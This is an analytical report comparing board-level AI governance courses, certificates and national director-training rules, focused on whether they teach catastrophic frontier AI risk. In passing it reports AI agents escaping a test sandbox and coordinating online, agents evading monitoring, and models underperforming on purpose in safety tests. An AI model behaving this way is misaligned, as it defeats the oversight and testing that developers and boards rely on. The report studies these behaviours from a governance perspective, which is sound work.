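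Half of the modules are about data, strategy, infrastructure and the executive in charge of them. This emphasis comes from Carnegie Mellon's programme for chief data and AI officers, which NACD says the course draws on. A director of a hospital group that keeps patient records in six incompatible systems may need these modules. A frontier developer already employs many experts in data and infrastructure, so its directors would probably gain least from this half.

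Directors who finish all ten modules take a final exam, and the price includes two attempts. NACD says that passing demonstrates "competency mastery of AI oversight". That is a large claim for a 22-hour course, and the programme page gives no pass mark, exam blueprint or renewal rule. The page's "Accreditation" line refers to 22 credits towards NACD's own director certification, not to recognition by an outside authority. The credential is a certificate programme with a test, which still puts it ahead of most director courses, as they seldom require participants to pass anything.

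### How other courses compare

INSEAD's *AI for Boards* is a four-day course for a small group in Fontainebleau, near Paris, and costs €11,600. INSEAD requires at least one year of board experience because participants learn partly through role play, simulations and discussion with one another. Unlike an online exam, this format could let a director practise refusing a chief executive who wants to launch within days, and find out how hard that is with colleagues watching.

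INSEAD awards its certificate on completion and lists no exam, so the certificate doesn't show how well a participant handled the role play. The four themes are how AI works, decisions informed by AI, the company's own AI capabilities, and ethical and regulatory risks. They score 7, with no subject named and no mention of the theft of model weights. A separate INSEAD web page gives the length as three days and lists sessions on financial crises and social movements. These seem to belong to a different course, so the score excludes them.

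The Sydney course costs A$1,395. Its aims include teaching participants to describe what AI can and can't do, find uses for it in their organisation, and understand the main features of AI governance. The course scores 5, with no points for tests, weights or frontier developers' legal duties. According to AICD's *AI Fluency for Directors Sprint*, the project is optional, but only people who complete it earn the university's digital badge. A director who lists "Completed the AI Fluency Sprint" on a CV may therefore have submitted no assessed work.

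The project may be more useful to a nominating committee than the badge. Participants write about how they might apply the course's ideas to a real situation, which need not come from their own organisation. A nominee for the board of a frontier AI company could have written about a decision to release a model. A committee that asks to read the project will learn more than it could from a quiz score.

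The Governance Institute of Australia's course is mainly for governance professionals who support a board, such as company secretaries. They learn to draft an AI policy, prepare a board paper and take minutes of the discussion. In the course outline, the Institute says the course is for experienced people but places it at the "emerging" level of its framework, where people still seek guidance from colleagues and managers. Participants also write an unmarked response to a case study and then see suggested answers.

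The case is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated income matching to claim money back from welfare recipients. The Institute blames failures of legal authority, accountability, transparency and ethical conduct rather than the technology. The lesson also applies to frontier developers, whose directors should know who is responsible for each decision and how worried staff can reach the board. But directors can have clear lines of responsibility and a certified management system and still not know whether a model is dangerous.

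One topic in the outline, "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), is close to loss of control. The Institute says these systems raise accountability questions that existing governance frameworks are "ill-equipped to answer". A teacher could also discuss agents that get round their monitoring, but the outline doesn't mention this. The course scores 7, again with no subject named.

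| Course | Length | Assessment | Price | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD certificate | 22 hours | Final exam, two attempts | $3,995–4,995 | 8 |
| INSEAD | 4 days | None listed | €11,600 | 7 |
| AICD and University of Sydney | 50 hours, of which 4.5 are live | Optional project | A$1,395 | 5 |
| Governance Institute of Australia | 6 hours | Quiz, 75% to pass, unlimited attempts | Not in the outline | 7 |
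| NACD board workshop | 2 hours | None listed | Not listed | 6 |

None of these courses lists any checklist subject by name. NACD's two-hour workshop scores higher than the Sydney course only because its objectives include broad phrases such as "enterprise risk", so the totals can't be used to rank the courses. Price is no better as a guide, since the most expensive course lists no test.

A course can appear strong on risk but still be designed for companies that buy AI. UNSW's *AI for Board Directors*, a two-day course for A$3,950, has sessions on risk management, law and future trends, and would score 7. But the university says it prepares directors to oversee "responsible AI adoption" and to protect long-term shareholder interests. Its coverage of future trends might include AI that speeds up AI research, or might be limited to upcoming office software.

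### A certificate for the whole board

NACD's *AI Strategy and Governance* describes a two-hour workshop that an instructor gives to a company's board, in person or online. The company then receives a certificate of completion in its own name, which it can mention in its proxy statement, the document that US companies send to shareholders before a vote. NACD says the workshop affirms "collective, not individual, governance readiness".

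Two hours can be enough for a board to agree on oversight roles and decision rights, which is one of the course's seven objectives. If an AI developer's board settles which committee can delay a launch, it has used the time well. But each objective gets only about 17 minutes on average.

NACD's description of its AI governance programme doesn't mention a test. NACD aims the workshop at full boards but doesn't say how many directors must attend for the company to get its certificate. If a frontier developer's proxy statement said, "In 2026 our board completed NACD's AI governance programme and received its certificate," an investor couldn't conclude from it that an outside body had tested the directors or that every director took part. The statement would still be true if four of the nine directors were replaced the following year, although nearly half the board might then never have attended.

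Reading the certificate as a judgement on how the company handles AI risk would be a more serious mistake. NACD markets the workshop to boards that want to signal "credible, verifiable governance maturity", but an outsider can verify only that a workshop took place. An instructor who spends two hours with a board hasn't inspected the company's safety framework, its test results or its record of acting on bad news. NACD says the workshop should add to directors' individual learning, but a company may leave that qualification out of its proxy statement.

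EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports that most investors who discussed boards' knowledge of AI wanted to know how the full board was building it, and didn't expect every board to have an AI expert. A few said that expertise should be proportionate to the size of the company's bet on AI. By that standard, a workshop would be far too little for a frontier developer, which bets nearly everything on AI. The developer's proxy statement would be more informative if it gave the date of the training, the directors who attended, the subjects covered, and anything the board changed as a result.

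### The providers' case

Providers can fairly say that they teach what most directors need, since most companies buy their AI or adapt someone else's. NACD's head of content, Friso van der Oord, said when the certificate launched that it gives directors the tools to "oversee AI adoption". Ray Garcia, who leads PwC's governance centre, told CIO Dive that "directors aren't expected to be technologists." A retailer's board has to know whether a chatbot is worth its cost, whether customers' data is safe and who answers for mistakes.

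The courses also match what directors worry about. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked 561 directors of US public companies to pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them in their oversight role. They most often chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property (69%), followed by large investments without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI that weakens human judgement (35%).

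Some of this also applies to a developer's board, whose directors need to challenge management, insist that named people are responsible, and notice when a report doesn't answer the question. Frontier developers also use AI heavily, so a director who has learned to ask who approved a new tool and what data it can access can ask the same about an unreleased model.

The argument fails where a buyer can rely on its supplier. If a bank's board asks whether a model could help someone make a weapon, management can show it the developer's published test results and consider other suppliers. The developer's board has no supplier to rely on, so it has to decide whether its own staff tested the model well enough and against the right threshold. A bank can also end most of its exposure by cancelling the contract, while a developer has no similar remedy if its model's weights are stolen.

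A developer should brief its directors on dangerous capabilities itself, but the briefings would come from the managers whose decisions the board is supposed to question. If those managers believe that a two-day test for such capabilities is enough, the directors may come to believe it too. An outside course is valuable to a frontier developer's board largely because it is independent of management, so it matters that these courses leave out the subjects on which the board most needs an independent view.

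### What surveys find about directors' knowledge

In PwC's survey of 594 directors, 71% said their board had to strengthen its AI skills. Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate* found that 66% of respondents thought their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. Deloitte collected its 695 responses in January and February 2025, nearly two years ago, so the figure may have fallen further.

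Assessments of what directors know about AI depend on who is asked and whom they are asked about. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 625 chief executives and board members in March. Three quarters of the board members rated their knowledge of AI as equal to or better than that of their peers, while nearly 40% of the chief executives said that boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Both groups have reasons to rate themselves too favourably, and a chief executive may also call a board uninformed because it disagrees with a plan.

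In April 2026 The Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 23% of 130 executives considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent and 25% barely or not at all fluent. It also found that disclosure of AI expertise among directors of large US companies in the S&P 500 index had risen only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while disclosure of cybersecurity expertise had risen from 15% to 27%. Shareholders have little besides official biographies to judge directors' knowledge of AI by, and some directors may know more than their biographies mention.

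Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports what public companies' boards had done in the previous six months to improve their understanding of AI. Of the 69 respondents, mainly corporate secretaries and lawyers, 77% reported briefings by management or education sessions during meetings, 39% reported education outside meetings, and 26% reported presentations by external experts. Only 4% said that AI competence had become a factor in evaluating directors. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites an NACD finding that 17% of boards have an AI education plan for directors.

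Better courses alone may not bring more knowledge onto boards, because boards recruit for other qualities. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors rated fit with the board's culture as very important in a new member, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Fit helps directors reach decisions together, but the board of a frontier AI company may also need someone willing to object when everyone else wants to launch a model. A board that recruits mainly for fit could pass over such a person.

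These figures are based on opinions, company disclosures and reports of how boards try to learn, not on tests of directors. The samples also come from business in general. Of the public companies in Deloitte's 2026 survey, 15% were in technology, media and telecommunications, and only a handful of companies in the world train frontier models. A director who is "highly fluent" by a retailer's standards may never have heard of a model that underperforms on purpose in a safety test.

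### Evidence that courses change what boards do

The figure most often used to promote AI knowledge on boards comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). Its researchers used keyword searches to identify directors who understood digital technology and AI, and counted a board as "savvy" if it had at least three. By this measure, 26% of boards were savvy in 2024, and their companies' average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) was 10.9 percentage points above the industry average. According to *Three Insights for the Week*, an MIT Sloan newsletter, the sample was 2,788 listed US companies with revenues above $1 billion, and those without savvy boards were 3.8 points below average.

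The sample is large and the gap is wide, but the study didn't test a course. Woerner defines digital savvy as an understanding developed through "experience and education", so a former software executive who never took a class could count. Profitable companies may also find it easier to attract digitally savvy directors. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), based on responses from 772 board members and executives, found that organisations whose boards regularly discussed AI reported better returns from it. But a board may discuss AI more often because the company's projects are already going well.

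Return on equity is also the wrong measure for catastrophic risk. A frontier developer could raise its return on equity by launching three months earlier with fewer tests, and the result would look excellent until something went wrong. A director who insisted on the extra three months of testing would lower it.

The providers' course pages include no results on whether participants acted differently afterwards. A convincing evaluation would have to observe directors at work, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison of trained and untrained boards. Providers could run a smaller test by giving directors a mock launch paper with planted faults, such as a test that lasted two days, a threshold that management changed after seeing the result, and a summary that left out the testers' doubts. Half the directors would read it before the course and half after, and the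 provider would count how many faults each group found and how many directors still voted to launch. A nominating committee could also use the paper to interview nominees, whatever certificates they hold.

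## Courses that do teach catastrophic AI risk

Directors who want to study dangerous models have to look outside the mainstream courses. Cambridge's business school offers the closest thing to a director course on the decisions an AI developer makes. AI safety organisations teach about dangerous models in much more detail, but mostly to people who want a career in AI safety.

### Cambridge's role-play and the OpenAI crisis

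AI Governance for Boards and CXOs, at Cambridge Judge Business School, takes three days and costs £5,000 plus VAT. The school scheduled the first run for July 2026 and a second for 30 November to 2 December.

In the second of the course's six modules, participants play the people who govern AI development. They weigh safety against speed, face competitors, and decide when to cooperate. A director may learn whether she would still vote for another month of tests after a rival announces its launch date.

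The fourth module simulates the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Participants work through a Harvard Business School case on these events, make decisions under pressure with incomplete information, and then redesign the company's governance. It's a good case for the board of a frontier AI company because it shows that directors can have the legal power to overrule a chief executive but lack the practical ability to do so. However, the board did not dismiss Altman over a test result, so participants could do well in the simulation without reading any test results.

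Other sessions cover committee design, directors' rights to information, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automated flight controls contributed to two fatal crashes. The board of a frontier AI company could use the session on information rights to decide whether directors receive its testers' full reports or only management's summary.

The course is still mostly about companies that use AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future* (2026), the programme's director, Matthew Grimes, gives examples from hiring, customer service and product design. One question he wants directors to ask applies more widely: "Which of our decisions have we inadvertently begun to outsource to AI". At a company where AI writes most of the code, an honest answer would cover much of checklist subject 3. Grimes also recommends "possibilistic" thinking, which means asking what could happen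 before how likely it is. That would keep a rare catastrophe on the risk register, but only if directors know what a model could do, and the school promises to teach them "without needing technical depth".

A frontier developer's board sometimes has to slow innovation. At the launch, however, Cambridge Judge Business School quoted Grimes praising Microsoft for treating governance "not as a brake on innovation" but as a condition of responsible growth.

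The outline scores 7 out of 16. It names subject 5, because choosing between safety and speed while developing AI is a decision about when to hold back. It has nothing on the theft of model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities, and only general headings for the other five subjects. Participants leave with an audit of their organisation's AI governance and a 90-day action plan, which other participants review. The school lists no exam.

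### BlueDot Impact's courses

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit founded in London in 2022, runs free online courses to train people for work on AI safety. *Frontier AI Governance* is the most relevant to a board and takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, then a two-hour discussion in a small group. BlueDot tells applicants that the course is not about corporate compliance.

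The first unit teaches participants to judge what developers say about their own models. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability escaped the test's sealed environment and coordinated with one another on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants read an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and note what it left unresolved. They then read parts of GPT-6 Astra's system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and tests. They look for what OpenAI made prominent, where its wording is vague and what it left out, as if preparing to brief someone important the next day.

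This exercise makes people read the evidence and find the weak points themselves, much as a director does with a launch paper. The directors' courses instead teach people to ask whether management has tested a model.

BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations* covers the difference between what a model can do and what it will do. Participants also ask how closely a test resembles real conditions and what changes when a task needs reliable rather than occasional success. An attacker who can try a thousand times needs to succeed only once. A director should therefore worry about a model that helps with a weapon in one attempt out of fifty, even though a customer would reject a product that worked so rarely.

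In the fourth unit, on AI that speeds up AI research, participants read OpenAI's account of its own use of AI in research. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* warns that more code and more agents don't automatically produce proportionately faster progress, and asks whether safety research would speed up as much as capabilities research. If it didn't, a company's testers would fall further behind with each new model, which a board would want to know before approving the next training run.

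The fifth unit comes closest to addressing a decision to halt development. Participants read Anthropic's safety framework, a draft treaty, and a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers in favour of tools to pace AI development. For BlueDot Impact's exercise *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, they write roughly one page on what they would restrict, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would allow work to restart. They must also answer the strongest objection to their proposal.

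*Finding Your Leverage Point*, the last unit of BlueDot Impact's course, is of little use to a board because participants write a personal career plan, ask their group to criticise it, and submit it.

BlueDot Impact recommends its 25-hour course *AGI Strategy* as a starting point. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The course outline, under *Racing to a Better Future*, includes AI progress that speeds up further AI progress. Participants also choose from four routes to harm: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics, and collapse of critical infrastructure. Gradual disempowerment means people hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they can no longer take them back. A participant who chose to study power concentration might spend little time on biological weapons.

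BlueDot requires no qualifications from applicants. It tells them, "We don't care about your CV," because it selects for drive and readiness to act. That is reasonable for a course meant to bring people into a new field, but it means a place on the course is not evidence of experience.

### The Center for AI Safety's course

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* is the longest of these courses. Participants spend eight weeks on readings and group discussions and four weeks on their own project, at about five hours a week, or 60 hours in all. The course is free and assumes no technical knowledge. The most recent cohort listed ran from November 2025 to February 2026, and the Center now invites people to register interest in future ones.

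*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), the course textbook, is free to read online, so anyone can check what the course covers. The contents list published with the Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* has sections on malicious use, "rogue AIs" and corporate governance. A chapter on safety engineering includes "Nines of reliability", on how often a safeguard fails, and "Tail events and black swans", on rare events with very large effects.

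Directors could use both ideas. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to get weapons advice from a model. A filter that stops 99% of them lets 100 through, and one that stops 99.9% lets 10 through. The two filters look almost the same on a management slide, but the weaker one fails ten times as often. Even ten successes may be far too many if one could start an epidemic.

The engineering chapter of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* also covers the safety culture that keeps a developer from putting profit first. This is closer to a board's work than what most technical courses teach. Projects vary widely in their relevance to directors. The Center has honoured one on protecting insiders who raise safety concerns, which would be useful preparation for a director, and another on attacks against a mathematical training method, which would help much less.

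Hendrycks, who directs the Center, also made a shorter version for Coursera. It has three modules, on what AI can do, its major risks, and governance.

### Coverage scores

*Frontier AI Governance* scores 13 on the coverage checklist, and *AGI Strategy* and the Center for AI Safety's course each score 10. The table gives the closest subject in each course outline.

| Checklist subject | Cambridge | Frontier AI Governance | AGI Strategy | Center for AI Safety |
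|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons and cyberattacks | AI futures: 1 | Hacking by AI agents: 2 | Catastrophic pandemics: 2 | Malicious use: 1 |
| 2. Loss of control | AI futures: 1 | Agents that escaped a sandbox: 2 | Gradual disempowerment: 2 | Rogue AIs: 2 |
| 3. AI-driven AI research and internal use | Governing AI development: 1 | Automated AI research: 2 | Intelligence explosion: 2 | Speed of AI development: 1 |
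| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | None: 0 | Independent evaluations: 2 | Constraining dangerous capabilities: 1 | Monitoring: 1 |
| 5. Safety frameworks and decisions to halt | Safety and speed: 2 | Anthropic's safety framework: 2 | Preventing dangerous training: 1 | Corporate governance: 1 |
| 6. Theft of model weights | None: 0 | Open weights: 1 | Building defences: 1 | Access to advanced AI: 1 |
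| 7. Duties specific to frontier developers | EU, UK and US regulation: 1 | Government oversight: 1 | None: 0 | National governance: 1 |
| 8. Unlikely but extreme losses | Risk and uncertainty: 1 | Catastrophic capabilities: 1 | Prioritising threats: 1 | Tail events: 2 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Subjects named | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

*Frontier AI Governance* names five catastrophic-risk subjects, while none of the professional exams or mainstream director courses names any. Part of the gap arises because BlueDot puts its reading lists online, while most director courses publish only headings, and a detailed syllabus has more chances to name a subject. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because entire BlueDot units cover topics that the other outlines never mention.

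None of the four outlines mentions the theft of model weights or the legal duties specific to frontier developers. A director who had taken all four courses would still need a briefing on who might steal the company's models and when the company must report an incident.

### Courses for officials

No course for directors offered in 2026 appears to teach frontier risk in detail. Officials have a little more choice, but their courses tend to focus on policy.

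Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance, Safety, and Risk Assessment for Policy Makers* starts with the history of AI policy and the main existing frameworks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, relaunched a course on US AI policy in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Students must complete a multi-part test and sign a statement of professional ethics to earn the AI Policy Certificate from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), according to its *AI Policy Clinics*. The test covers AI history, issues and institutions, regulation, and research methods. None of those headings names a catastrophic risk, so the certificate does not cover the subject matter of BlueDot's courses, which have no test.

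### What the certificates leave out

BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety award certificates for completing their courses, so holding one proves much less than a reader of the syllabus might assume.

| Course | Required work | What a certificate shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Governance* | Exercises and discussions; no graded test listed | Completion |
| *AGI Strategy* | Reading, writing and discussions; final one-page plan optional | Completion |
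| Center for AI Safety | Attendance and a project; no grade listed | Attendance and a submitted project |

Neither organisation lists a supervised exam. Participants do most of the written work at home, where they could use an AI model to produce a competent page in under a minute on when to slow AI development. Relying on a model would be harder during two hours of live discussion, but the facilitator doesn't have to certify that each participant understood the material.

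The course pages mention no accreditor, renewal requirement or procedure for withdrawing a certificate. As with most course certificates, someone who finished in 2026 could still list the course in 2031, whatever they had done since.

BlueDot also revises its syllabus quickly. An earlier description gave *Frontier AI Governance* 25 hours rather than 40, and BlueDot's *The Proposal Landscape* still marks several topics "wip" (work in progress). Two holders of the same certificate may therefore have studied quite different things, and without a fixed exam blueprint an outsider can't easily tell what either was taught. But BlueDot added an incident from the summer of 2026 within months, whereas the IAPP's current exam outline took effect in February 2026, before the incident happened. For a subject that changes this fast, an up-to-date course without an exam may well prepare a director better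 than a secure exam on last year's material, although it gives outsiders less proof of what the director learned.

A BlueDot Impact certificate on a CV could represent two hours of work or forty, depending on the course. The self-paced *Future of AI* takes about two hours and ends in a certificate that BlueDot calls "industry-recognised".

The providers also don't publish how many people have finished each course. On its *AGI Strategy* page, BlueDot claims more than 10,000 alumni in one place and 12,000 people trained in another, across all its courses. The Center for AI Safety gives no total on its course page.

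### Do the courses teach one school of thought?

A legislator who proposed sending directors on these courses would soon hear that they are partisan, and there is some basis for this objection. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a priority. A jobs and training board for the movement lists BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* and gives greater engagement with the movement as one of the course's benefits. BlueDot addresses its description of *AGI Strategy* to people who already doubt that AI developers have a serious plan. A director who thinks the danger is overstated might feel out of place.

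The subject itself has much wider support. The international review by Bengio and colleagues had civil society reviewers including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first to pass of the few state bills designed to do so. The US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, with bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

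This answers the charge that catastrophic risk is only one camp's concern, but a course can still teach it one-sidedly. BlueDot acknowledges that most readings in its unit on AI-driven research share the assumption that the task is to control who does what with AI. It adds an essay by Michael Nielsen, who argues that the deeper danger is the power new knowledge gives to whoever has it. The unit on slowing development also includes Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire.

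These are real disagreements, but within a fairly narrow range. Belrose's essay is about whether a pause would work, and Nielsen's is about where the danger lies. A balanced course for directors would also include someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and that heavy precautions would cost more than they save. Directors will hear that argument from colleagues, investors and perhaps the chief executive, and they need practice in judging it on the evidence. The Center for AI Safety's course partly meets this need by drawing on safety engineering and economics, which have their own standards of evidence and long histories outside AI.

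### The providers' interest in the subject

BlueDot's mission is to build a workforce for the transition to advanced AI, and it has raised $35 million. If people stopped worrying about advanced AI, they would have less reason to fund BlueDot or apply to its courses. That gives BlueDot a reason to emphasise the danger, even if everyone there believes the danger is real.

Almost every provider has an interest in what it teaches. Business schools and professional bodies sell courses for fees, which gives them a reason to tell directors that a few days' study will be enough. BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety do not charge participants. Excluding every organisation with a stake in AI risk would also exclude many of the people who know most about it. The usual remedy, as in certification of persons, is to separate teaching from assessment. An independent examiner could set questions that a sceptic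 and a worried researcher would both accept as fair. These courses have no independent examiner, so the providers' interests are a stronger objection to the certificates than to the teaching.

BlueDot's ties to frontier developers may matter more to a board than any exaggeration of the risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI come first on its list of alumni employers, and it tells *AGI Strategy* applicants that they will meet people "who can open doors" for them. That helps someone starting a career, but a nominee who took the course hoping for a job at one of these companies may find it harder, as a director, to tell its managers that their model isn't ready.

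## How existing rules make directors take a course or pass a test

Directors take the courses and exams described so far by choice. A legislator could change that by writing a director requirement, which is a law, listing rule, contract or company rule that makes a qualification a condition of sitting on a board or board committee. India, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United States already have such rules or similar ones. They concern company law, sustainability and accounting rather than AI, but a legislator could copy or reject their methods.

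| | What the rule demands | Time allowed | Proof of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Registration and an online test, with exemptions | Two years, or three for a fee | A mark of at least 50% |
| Malaysia | A training programme in two parts | 18 months for Part II | Completion |
| Hong Kong | Yearly training, plus 12 or 24 hours for first-time directors | 18 months for the hours | The company's published record |
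| United States | A statement on whether the audit committee has a financial expert | Every annual report | The board's own judgement |

### India's test for independent directors

Independent directors are meant to check a company's management from outside. In India, anyone who is or wants to be an independent director must register in a national databank, according to the Independent Director's Databank's *FAQ*. The Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs, a body under the corporate affairs ministry, runs the databank and sets the test. Registration costs 5,000 rupees for a year or 25,000 for life, plus tax. Business Standard's *Wanted, a fit and proper director* (2026) reports 42,979 registered directors in May 2026.

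Directors without an exemption must pass the Independent Director's Databank's *Self-Assessment Test* within two years of registering. Its subjects include company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance. Candidates take it online in a one-hour slot. The multiple-choice questions come from 42 optional study modules. Candidates need 50% overall to pass and can retake the test as often as they like, with a day between attempts. If these four subjects carry equal marks, a candidate could pass on the two law subjects alone.

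The exemptions are wide. They cover anyone who has spent three years as a director or senior manager of a listed company or a large unlisted public company. Senior civil servants and financial regulators with relevant experience also qualify after three years, while lawyers, accountants and company secretaries need ten years in practice. Exempting experienced directors makes some sense for company law, which they can hardly avoid on a board. It would make much less sense for AI, because a director could serve on a retailer's board for thirty years without ever seeing a test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model.

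A director who misses the deadline can buy another year for 1,000 rupees plus tax, so someone can join a board and pass the test up to three years later. If the director still hasn't passed by then, the institute deletes their profile, but they can apply to register again. Independent directors must also declare to their boards that they have complied with the registration rules, according to the text published by ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants.

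India's government has repeatedly relaxed its test requirement for independent directors since 2019. BloombergQuint's *Government To Introduce Online Proficiency Test For Independent Directors* reported the original pass mark and exemption. Amendments published by ICAI later doubled the time directors have to pass the test and cut the experience needed for an exemption.

| | Original rule | Current or final rule |
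|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 60% | 50% |
| Time to pass | One year | Two years, or three for a fee |
| Experience that exempts a company director | 10 years | 3 years |
| Time for existing independent directors to register | 3 months | 13 months, ending in December 2020 |

There seems to be no published study of whether the test made independent directors better at their job, and the databank's pages about the test give no pass rate. Some well-known Indian failures also involved problems that a test of company law would do little to fix. After the accounting fraud at Satyam in 2009, independent directors faced questions about whether the board had challenged management enough. In other cases, Business Standard reports, directors said they couldn't see everything that happened in a sprawling network of companies.

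India's securities regulator, SEBI, now wants directors to keep learning. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in November that one-off induction and occasional training were no longer enough, according to Prokerala's *SEBI mulls capacity building network for independent directors* (2026). SEBI is considering a network where independent directors would discuss case studies and prepare for problems in areas such as cybersecurity and AI.

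A 2026 bill would also make boards assess whether a new director is "fit and proper". A parliamentary committee recommended deleting this requirement because it left too much to later rules, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*. Others objected that companies could misuse the test to remove a director. At a frontier developer, colleagues could use it to remove a director who keeps asking for longer safety tests.

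### Compulsory training in Malaysia and Hong Kong

Bursa Malaysia, the country's stock exchange, makes directors of listed companies take its Mandatory Accreditation Programme, which trains directors rather than accrediting certifiers. Part I covers directors' roles, duties and liabilities and their obligations under the listing rules. Part II, on sustainability, followed in 2023, as announced in Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC, Bursa Roll Out Mandatory Sustainability Onboarding Programme for Directors of PLCs* (2023).

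The duty comes from paragraph 15.08 of the exchange's listing requirements, according to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025). Since August 2023, first-time directors of newly listed or transferred companies have had 18 months to complete Part II.

Malaysia is the closest precedent for adding AI to directors' compulsory training, because its stock exchange added a new subject, sustainability, to training that directors already had to take. People still disagree about how to measure sustainability, as they do about AI risk, and it is easier to require a course on an unsettled subject than to set a test with right answers. But Fintech News Malaysia (2023) describes the sustainability course, Part II, as baseline knowledge, and the course has to suit both banks and palm oil producers. A Part III on AI for the same audience would probably resemble the general director courses,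 which name nothing on the coverage checklist.

Hong Kong's rules took effect on 1 July 2025. HKEX's *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024), from the company that runs the exchange, lists five topics on which all directors of listed companies must train each year:

- the roles of the board, its committees and its directors
- legal duties and the listing rules
- corporate governance, environmental and social matters
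- risk management and internal controls
- developments and strategies in the company's own industry

The yearly training has no minimum length. First-time directors must complete 24 hours within 18 months of appointment, or 12 hours if, in the previous three years, they have sat on the board of a company listed elsewhere. People who return after more than three years away from Hong Kong boards count as first-time directors. The rules exempt overseas companies with only a secondary listing in Hong Kong.

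Directors don't take a test, and they can choose any training provider. In-house briefings, the exchange's webcasts and private reading all count, according to HKEX's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2011), last updated in February 2026. So does training that directors already do as solicitors or accountants, if it covers the right topics. The company must publish the hours, topics and type of training each first-time director has completed, and any hours still to complete. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on disclosure, although a director who gives the exchange materially false information may face criminal liability.

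HKEX softened its plan after a consultation, even though 87% of respondents supported minimum hours for first-time directors. It introduced the 12-hour option, let directors who change boards within three years keep their completed hours, and delayed the start by six months. Some respondents wanted directors to finish training before appointment, and others wanted recognised outside bodies to teach it. HKEX kept the 18-month deadline and set no format, saying that companies and directors were best placed to choose.

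Suppose a frontier AI developer listed its shares in Hong Kong and appointed a retired banker to its board in January 2027. She would have until July 2028 to complete her 24 hours of required training, and by then she might have voted on several model releases. She could spend 23 of the hours on board roles, law, governance and internal controls, and one on a briefing from the company's head of safety.

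HKEX suggests that in-house training may suit industry-specific topics, while outside providers may be better for legal duties. This advice is backwards for a frontier developer, because dangerous capabilities are an industry-specific topic and the one where an independent teacher matters most.

### The financial expert under Sarbanes-Oxley

US law defines what a financial expert is and requires public companies to disclose whether they have one on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write the detailed rules. Under the rule that the SEC (2003) adopted, a company's annual report must name at least one "audit committee financial expert" and state whether that person is independent of management, or explain why the committee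 has none.

The expert must have all five of these attributes:

- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements
- the ability to assess how a company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating comparably complex accounts, or of actively supervising people who do
- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting
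- an understanding of what an audit committee does

The board decides whether someone qualifies as an expert, and there is no exam. The SEC says the expertise should come from experience and not just education, so a certificate alone can't make someone an expert. Its first draft listed factors for boards to weigh, including certification by a recognised private body, but it removed the list after commenters warned that boards might use it as a mechanical checklist. The SEC also refused to let earlier service on an audit committee qualify anyone automatically, which is stricter than India's exemption for sitting directors.

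Companies did win a looser definition. The draft required direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts, which would have excluded many investment bankers and financial analysts. The final rule accepts people who have analysed accounts in depth. It also accepts "other relevant experience", which the company must briefly describe. But the SEC insisted that one person have all five attributes. A committee can't claim an expert by combining its members' knowledge, although NACD's certificate for whole boards might encourage that approach.

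A company without an expert complies with the rule if it says so and explains why, but it must decide whether anyone qualifies. To reassure candidates, the SEC added a safe harbour, under which being named as the expert doesn't increase a director's duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's.

### Why the SEC dropped the idea for cybersecurity

In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose any cybersecurity expertise on their boards, in annual reports and when shareholders vote on directors. The proposal did not define "expertise" but suggested that companies consider work experience and certifications, among other things. It included a similar safe harbour.

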